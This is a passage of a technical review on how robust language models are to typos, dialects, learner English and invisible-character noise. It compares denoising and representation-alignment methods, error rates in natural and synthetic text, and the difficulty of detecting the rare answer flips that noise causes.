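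The main alternative was self-denoising, in which the model first corrects the errors in the instruction and then follows it. The table shows the share of their accuracy on clean instructions that the models lost.

| Method | Word replacements | Character edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 7.7% |
| Alignment | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| Self-denoising | 13.0% | 1.6% |
| Trained self-denoising, repeated | 7.2% | 3.0% |

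Alignment removed 33.8% of the loss on average, compared with 41.7% for plain self-denoising and 59.2% for the trained version. For character edits, which most resemble typos, alignment removed only 31% of the loss, while plain self-denoising removed 79%. Alignment was slightly better than plain self-denoising for word replacements.

The training data may explain some of this. The alignment adapters were trained on 2,882 pairs of clean and altered text, and most of the methods that produced those pairs changed words or whole sentences. Agrawal and colleagues trained the denoiser in the last row on the same pairs, which also made it better at word replacements and worse at character edits. But the trained denoiser still beat alignment on both, so the training data isn't the whole explanation.

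Self-denoising also reduces representation distance. If the model recovers the original instruction exactly, every token has its clean hidden state at every layer, so the distance is zero. Alignment targeted the average hidden state at one layer, which can match the clean average even when individual tokens' states are wrong. The experiment therefore compares a partial reduction in distance with one that is sometimes complete. Agrawal and colleagues do not report how much distance remained after alignment, so alignment's smaller benefit could mean that the adapters had not learned to align new instructions very well.

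### Choosing where to reduce the distance

Alignment worked better in a study of models that write code, *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In one example, the prompt asked for a function that returns "2^n modulo p". CodeLlama wrote a correct function, but when the prompt contained the typos "mmodulo" and "numerixs", it wrote one that multiplied $n$ by 2 instead of raising 2 to the power $n$.

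Their method, CREME, takes one clean prompt and its noisy version and uses patching to find the layer where clean hidden states restore the most accuracy. It then adjusts a single weight matrix in that layer to minimize

$$L = \mathrm{MSE}(h^{\text{noisy}}, h^{\text{clean}}) + \lambda\, \mathrm{MSE}(h^{\text{clean, edited}}, h^{\text{clean}})$$

MSE is the average squared distance between hidden states. The first term pulls the noisy states towards the clean ones, and the second keeps the edit from moving the clean states. Although neither term rewards correct programs, the share of noisy prompts for which the model's first program passed its tests rose by 63% in relative terms. A rise from 20% to 32.6%, for example, would be a 63% relative increase. Accuracy on clean prompts changed by no more than one point.

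CREME's result is the best evidence that reducing representation distance can itself improve robustness. But CREME chooses which layer to edit by the layer's effect on the output, and uses distance only to break ties. An edit based on one pair restored at most 30% of the accuracy on prompts with the same kind of error, so the edit may be largely specific to that pair.

The result also conflicts with Labiosa and colleagues' advice to avoid the layers that patching identifies. They trained their adapters on whole solutions and did nothing to protect clean input, whereas CREME makes a narrow edit and penalizes changes to the clean states. That difference may matter more than the choice of layer.

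Other researchers align the model's outputs instead of its hidden states. In *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to give the right answer's tokens similar probabilities under clean and noisy prompts, and different ones under an unrelated prompt. The unrelated prompt discourages the model from responding identically to everything, which would make it stable but useless. Average accuracy was 3.64% higher than with an earlier method called CoIN. However, *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) points out that a response can stay close to the original overall and still change a crucial name or conclusion.

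### Why the two directions give different results

Training on errors made translation models robust and reduced the distance in nearly every case, while training to reduce the distance has had mixed results. Some of this contrast may come from differences in the studies' models, tasks and errors rather than from what the models were trained to do, but the margin argument gives a reason to expect such a contrast.

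Suppose again that the sign of the first coordinate decides the answer, and that a typo moves the hidden state from (0.2, 3) to (−0.4, 3). If training halves the shift, the noisy state becomes (−0.1, 3). The cosine distance falls by 75%, from 0.020 to 0.005, but the answer is still wrong because the first coordinate is still negative. Training on the answer would push that coordinate above zero, which in this case also brings the state closer to the clean one. A smaller distance can therefore accompany robustness, but it doesn't ensure robustness unless the shift shrinks enough in the directions that affect the output.

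A more decisive experiment would train several copies of one model on the same noisy examples with different weights on a distance penalty, and measure distance, clean accuracy and noisy accuracy for each. If copies with smaller distances had higher noisy accuracy at equal clean accuracy, the smaller distance would be contributing to their robustness.

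## Natural errors and the demands of the task

Most of the experiments so far used a program to insert errors and tested one kind of task. People make different errors from those a program inserts. They also use the same model for different tasks, such as judging the tone of a review, solving a mathematics problem or extracting a drug dose. These tasks require different information from a text, so an internal measurement that predicts failures in one may not predict them in another.

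### Some tasks need exact words and others only the gist

In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) used ten collections of writing that annotators had corrected to estimate how often people make errors. They counted errors in spelling, grammar and punctuation, as well as missing accents in Czech.

| Writers | Tokens with errors |
|---|---|
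| English, native students | 4.7% |
| English, learners | 6.6–11.7% |
| Czech, native students | 5.8% |
| Czech, web discussions | 15.6% |
| Czech, learners | 22.1% |
| German, learners | 16.8% |

They then inserted errors at these rates into clean text and tested systems built for single tasks. With Czech learners' errors, a system that converts words to their dictionary form ("went" to "go") made 20 times as many mistakes as on clean text, while one that labels parts of speech made 8 times as many. The first has to produce every letter of the correct word, but the second can often still label a misspelled noun correctly. The ratios overstate the contrast if the first system made fewer mistakes than the second on clean text, where its error rate must have been 5% or less to rise 20-fold.

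Scores fell roughly in a straight line as errors increased, whichever group of writers the errors imitated. Náplava and colleagues conclude that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of error types. Capital letters are an exception when the task is to find names. Putting English text in lower case cut the score from 91.7 to 49.0. The German score fell only from 82.7 to 73.6, in a language where every noun is capitalized. Counting errors may therefore predict the damage within one task, but the slope has to be estimated separately for each task.

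For example, suppose a patient means to write "Dr Hansen was wonderful and put me on 15 mg" but types "51 mg". A model asked to judge the message's tone will call it positive either way, but a model asked to extract the dose will return 51 mg, which could be dangerous. In a decoder-only model, if the message comes before the instruction, the message's hidden states are the same for both tasks. Any representation distance or probe score computed from them is therefore also the same, although one answer is right and the other wrong. Only a measurement taken after the instruction could differ between the two tasks.

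A reader could not work out the intended dose from "51 mg" either. The misspelling "Dr Hasnen" gives the same contrast if the model copies it into its answer, but here a reader could probably guess the intended name.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found a similar effect in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They altered 10% of the words in each question, either by swapping two neighbouring characters or by replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key. When a swap hit a number in a GSM8K mathematics problem, 77% of the previously correct answers were marked wrong, compared with 33% when no number was hit. Many of these are not really failures, because if a swap turns 15 apples into 51, a model that correctly solves the altered problem will not give the recorded answer. But the contrast doesn't depend only on numbers.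 In problems padded with irrelevant sentences, swaps in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21 points, compared with 2.5 points for swaps in an irrelevant part of the same length.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much of the model's attention went to the altered tokens, an internal response to noise distinct from representation distance and error detectability. This attention did not track the loss of accuracy across tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, altered tokens drew less attention in GSM8K than in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, yet swapping characters lowered accuracy by 28 points on GSM8K and only 8 on BoolQ. A passage often contains other clues to a misspelled word, but a number in a mathematics problem may appear only once. Within GSM8K, attention did not significantly improve the prediction of flips once the researchers accounted for whether a swap had altered a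 number.

Dialects are not errors, but their effect on models can also be compared across tasks. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that three models had answered correctly in standard American English and asked them again in Appalachian English. The models then got 0.8 to 1.9% of the science questions in SciQ wrong and 6.2 to 13.2% of the exam questions in MMLU, with each model's failure rate about seven times as high on MMLU. SciQ's questions may be easier, which would leave the models a larger margin for error.

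Errors in a prompt can affect some parts of a task more than others. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) put errors in the instruction to translate a text. Spelling errors did the most harm, mainly by making models less likely to follow the instruction, for example to write in the requested language. They had less effect on the quality of the translation.

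### How people's errors differ from a program's

Many experiments use far more errors than people make. Native English students have an error rate of 4.7%, which also includes grammar and punctuation errors. Zhu and colleagues altered between 5 and 30% of words, so only their lowest rate is close to the students' rate. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered about half of all words in its standard typo test.

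Natural and artificial errors also differ in how they are spread across sentences. Náplava and colleagues found it necessary to model how much the error rate varies between sentences, while many programs that add errors give every word the same chance of one. In 100 sentences of 20 words with an error rate of 5%, errors placed independently would leave about 36 sentences clean. If the same 100 errors were packed into ten sentences, 90 would be clean. The average rate is the same, but the two sets could produce very different numbers of flips.

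Programs also alter different words than people do. A random swap can change a number as easily as an ordinary word, whereas the list of human misspellings in the diffusion-model study changed no numbers. Simulations based on learners' essays, like the one by Yin and colleagues, copy which words people confuse but may put those errors in unnatural places. Dialect spellings can differ more from the standard form than a typical synthetic typo does. In *Make Every Letter Count* (2025), pairs of Bavarian and German words differed by 2.6 character edits on average, although some of those pairs were not translations of each other.

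Some misspellings are deliberate. Sperduti and Moreo give the example of stretching "wow" with extra letters for emphasis. A model that corrected this spelling would lose information that could help it judge the writer's mood.

It is hard to establish whether noisy text keeps its meaning. Romanou and colleagues asked GPT-5 to compare original questions with versions that had typos, missing small words, or merged or split words. It judged that 99.8% kept the information needed for the answer, and it agreed with human annotators on 94% of a smaller sample. But GPT-5 saw both versions, so it didn't have to recover the meaning from the noisy one alone. For *perturber*, a different model judged that only 74% of word-level alterations kept the same meaning, though that test used a stricter question and just six source texts.

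The best test of natural errors pairs text that people actually wrote with a corrected version. Náplava and colleagues collected 2,223 Czech sentences from users of a translation website and had them corrected and translated into English. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with the reference translation.

| System | Users' text | Corrected text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 | 7.6 |
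| Trained with simulated errors | 47.0 | 50.5 | 3.5 |
| Clean-trained, with automatic correction first | 44.1 | 50.4 | 6.3 |

Training on simulated errors removed about half of the drop in performance caused by real ones, so the simulation captured much of what made users' text difficult. The study did not measure hidden states, but its sentence pairs would suit a study of representation distance, because they provide the users' text, a clean version and a way to score the output.

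### How well recent models cope

In *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*, Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024) compared vectors for clean and corrupted text and took the results as evidence that large models could largely handle noisy text. On learners' essays, an OpenAI embedding model gave cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.98, depending on how many kinds of corruption they combined.

They did not test whether task performance held up, and their own results show why similarity can't replace that test. BERT's similarities were just as high, but inserted characters clearly lowered its score in Moradi and Samwald's tests. LLaMA's similarity was at most 0.50 on the same essays, yet it corrected errors about as well as ChatGPT, scoring 35.2 to ChatGPT's 36.1. In *Brittlebench*, a separate embedding model gave the original and altered questions an average similarity of 0.962, but the alterations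 still lowered the scores of the models Romanou and colleagues tested.

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, 2025) tested models on text that looks normal to people but is very hard for models to process. They inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every visible one, a method intended to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. With one insertion per letter, the word "the" becomes six tokens. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

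| Model | Clean | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The models score within three points of each other on clean input, but from 10% to 88.5% with one insertion. On 100 programming problems, DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell from 60.8 to 40.8 with three insertions, while Qwen3-30B's score in reasoning mode fell from 53.2 to 0.8.

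Zhuo and colleagues propose that models recover the text in two ways. In the explicit way, the model writes out a clean version of the question before solving it. With one insertion and reasoning mode off, Qwen3-30B did this in 67% of its answers. It solved 93% of the problems it rewrote correctly, 28% of those it rewrote with mistakes, and 33% of those it did not rewrite. Easier problems may also be easier to rewrite, but rewriting itself seems to help. Telling the model to remove the noise first raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and showing it one example raised it to 78.8%.

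The other way is implicit. When Qwen3-30B rewrote a question, it produced whole words instead of copying one letter at a time, which suggests that it had already recovered the words internally. The cosine similarity between its clean and noisy hidden states was above 0.6 at most layers, so the representation distance was below 0.4. In one problem, the similarity fell as the model read more of the noisy text. In a separate test, adding a long irrelevant introduction with the same noise cut accuracy from 43.4% to 5.2%, although the introduction did almost no harm without noise. Distance and failure rate may therefore both increase with the length of the noisy text, but Zhuo and colleagues did not test whether the model failed more often on problems with larger distances. Measuring distance only on the question could also miss recovery that happens while the model writes its answer.

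Ordinary typos still cause problems for commercial models. The table shows average accuracy on the four tasks that Zhu and colleagues used, when 10% of words contain errors.

| Model | Clean | Neighbouring keys | Swapped characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
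| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes GPT-5.4 more fragile, but they tested the commercial models on only 100 questions per task, and the gap between the two reasoning settings under keyboard errors is about two standard errors. Step-by-step reasoning slightly helped Claude Opus 4.5 in Romanou and colleagues' tests, reducing its average loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

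The size of the loss also depends heavily on the setup. In three of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the same rate of keyboard errors lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 5, 18 and 38 points. The experiments used different samples of questions and probably different prompts.

The most harmful kind of word-level noise in *Brittlebench* lowered accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Typos alone lowered Claude's accuracy on MMLU by only about 2%, even though they affected about half the words. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports a larger loss on MMLU for GPT-4o mini, whose accuracy fell from 82.1% to 74.9% when 5% of words had typos. It fell to 68.8% when 75% of words had typos, so more than half of the drop had already occurred at the 5% level.

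Learner English affects models in ways that typo tests don't measure. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 open-weight models on variants of real writing requests. The models mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the request, though not its misspellings, and gave noticeably worse responses to the least fluent requests. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) combined eight simulated varieties of learner English with typos. The combination usually harmed performance more than either alone, but not by the sum of the two effects, and results on open-ended tasks were mixed. Someone who tested a model on typos and learner English separately could therefore misjudge its performance on text that contains both.

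None of these studies measured hidden states in GPT-5.4, GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5, because the companies do not make those states available. The internal evidence comes from open-weight models, most of them much smaller, and whether it applies to the strongest models is unknown. The commercial models tested are also no longer their makers' newest.

### Why rare failures are hard to predict

Noise can change more answers than the drop in average accuracy suggests. Swapping easily confused words, such as "of" and "off", lowered accuracy by an average of 0.85 points on the 1,172 science questions used with *perturber*, or about ten questions. But around fifty answers changed in each model. For example, one model correctly chose wind as the answer to "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" but chose snow when "of" became "off". If all of the changes were between right and wrong,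 about 30 answers went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. Changes from wrong to right may also explain why some small models in *LANTERN* (2026) scored higher with noise than without it.

Thirty flips in 1,172 questions is a rate of 2.6%, and natural errors may cause even fewer. Such rare flips make it harder to build a useful detector. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 answers flip, and that a detector catches 80% of the flips but wrongly flags 20% of the other answers. It would catch 80 flips and raise 1,980 false alarms, so only about 4% of its 2,060 alarms would be correct. The table shows how these results change if flips become more common and the detector stays the same.

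| Answers that flip | Flips caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 1,980 | 4% |
| 5% | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| 10% | 800 | 1,800 | 31% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 1,400 | 63% |

This example is optimistic. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, the detector would have an AUROC of about 0.88, higher than any of the failure predictors that researchers tested on noisy text. With the typical gap in distance that Labiosa and colleagues found in Phi-3.5's late layers, a detector that caught 80% of flips would also flag 63% of the other answers. If 1% of answers flipped, only 1.3% of the flagged answers would be flips, barely better than the 1% expected from choosing answers at random.

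Rare flips also make a detector hard to evaluate. A test with 500 questions and a flip rate of 1% contains only five flips. An AUROC of 0.64 would then have a standard error of about 0.13, so the result could easily be due to chance. With 50 flips, the standard error would be about 0.04. Heavy noise causes enough failures to study, but a detector that works on heavily corrupted text may not work on the errors people usually make.

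The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the task. With the 80% detector and a 1% flip rate, someone would have to check about 26 answers for each flip caught. That is too many for judging the tone of reviews, but it might be worthwhile for drug doses, where a mistake is dangerous and asking the patient to confirm takes a few seconds. But a simpler rule for doses is to ask the patient to confirm every number, which doesn't require access to hidden states.
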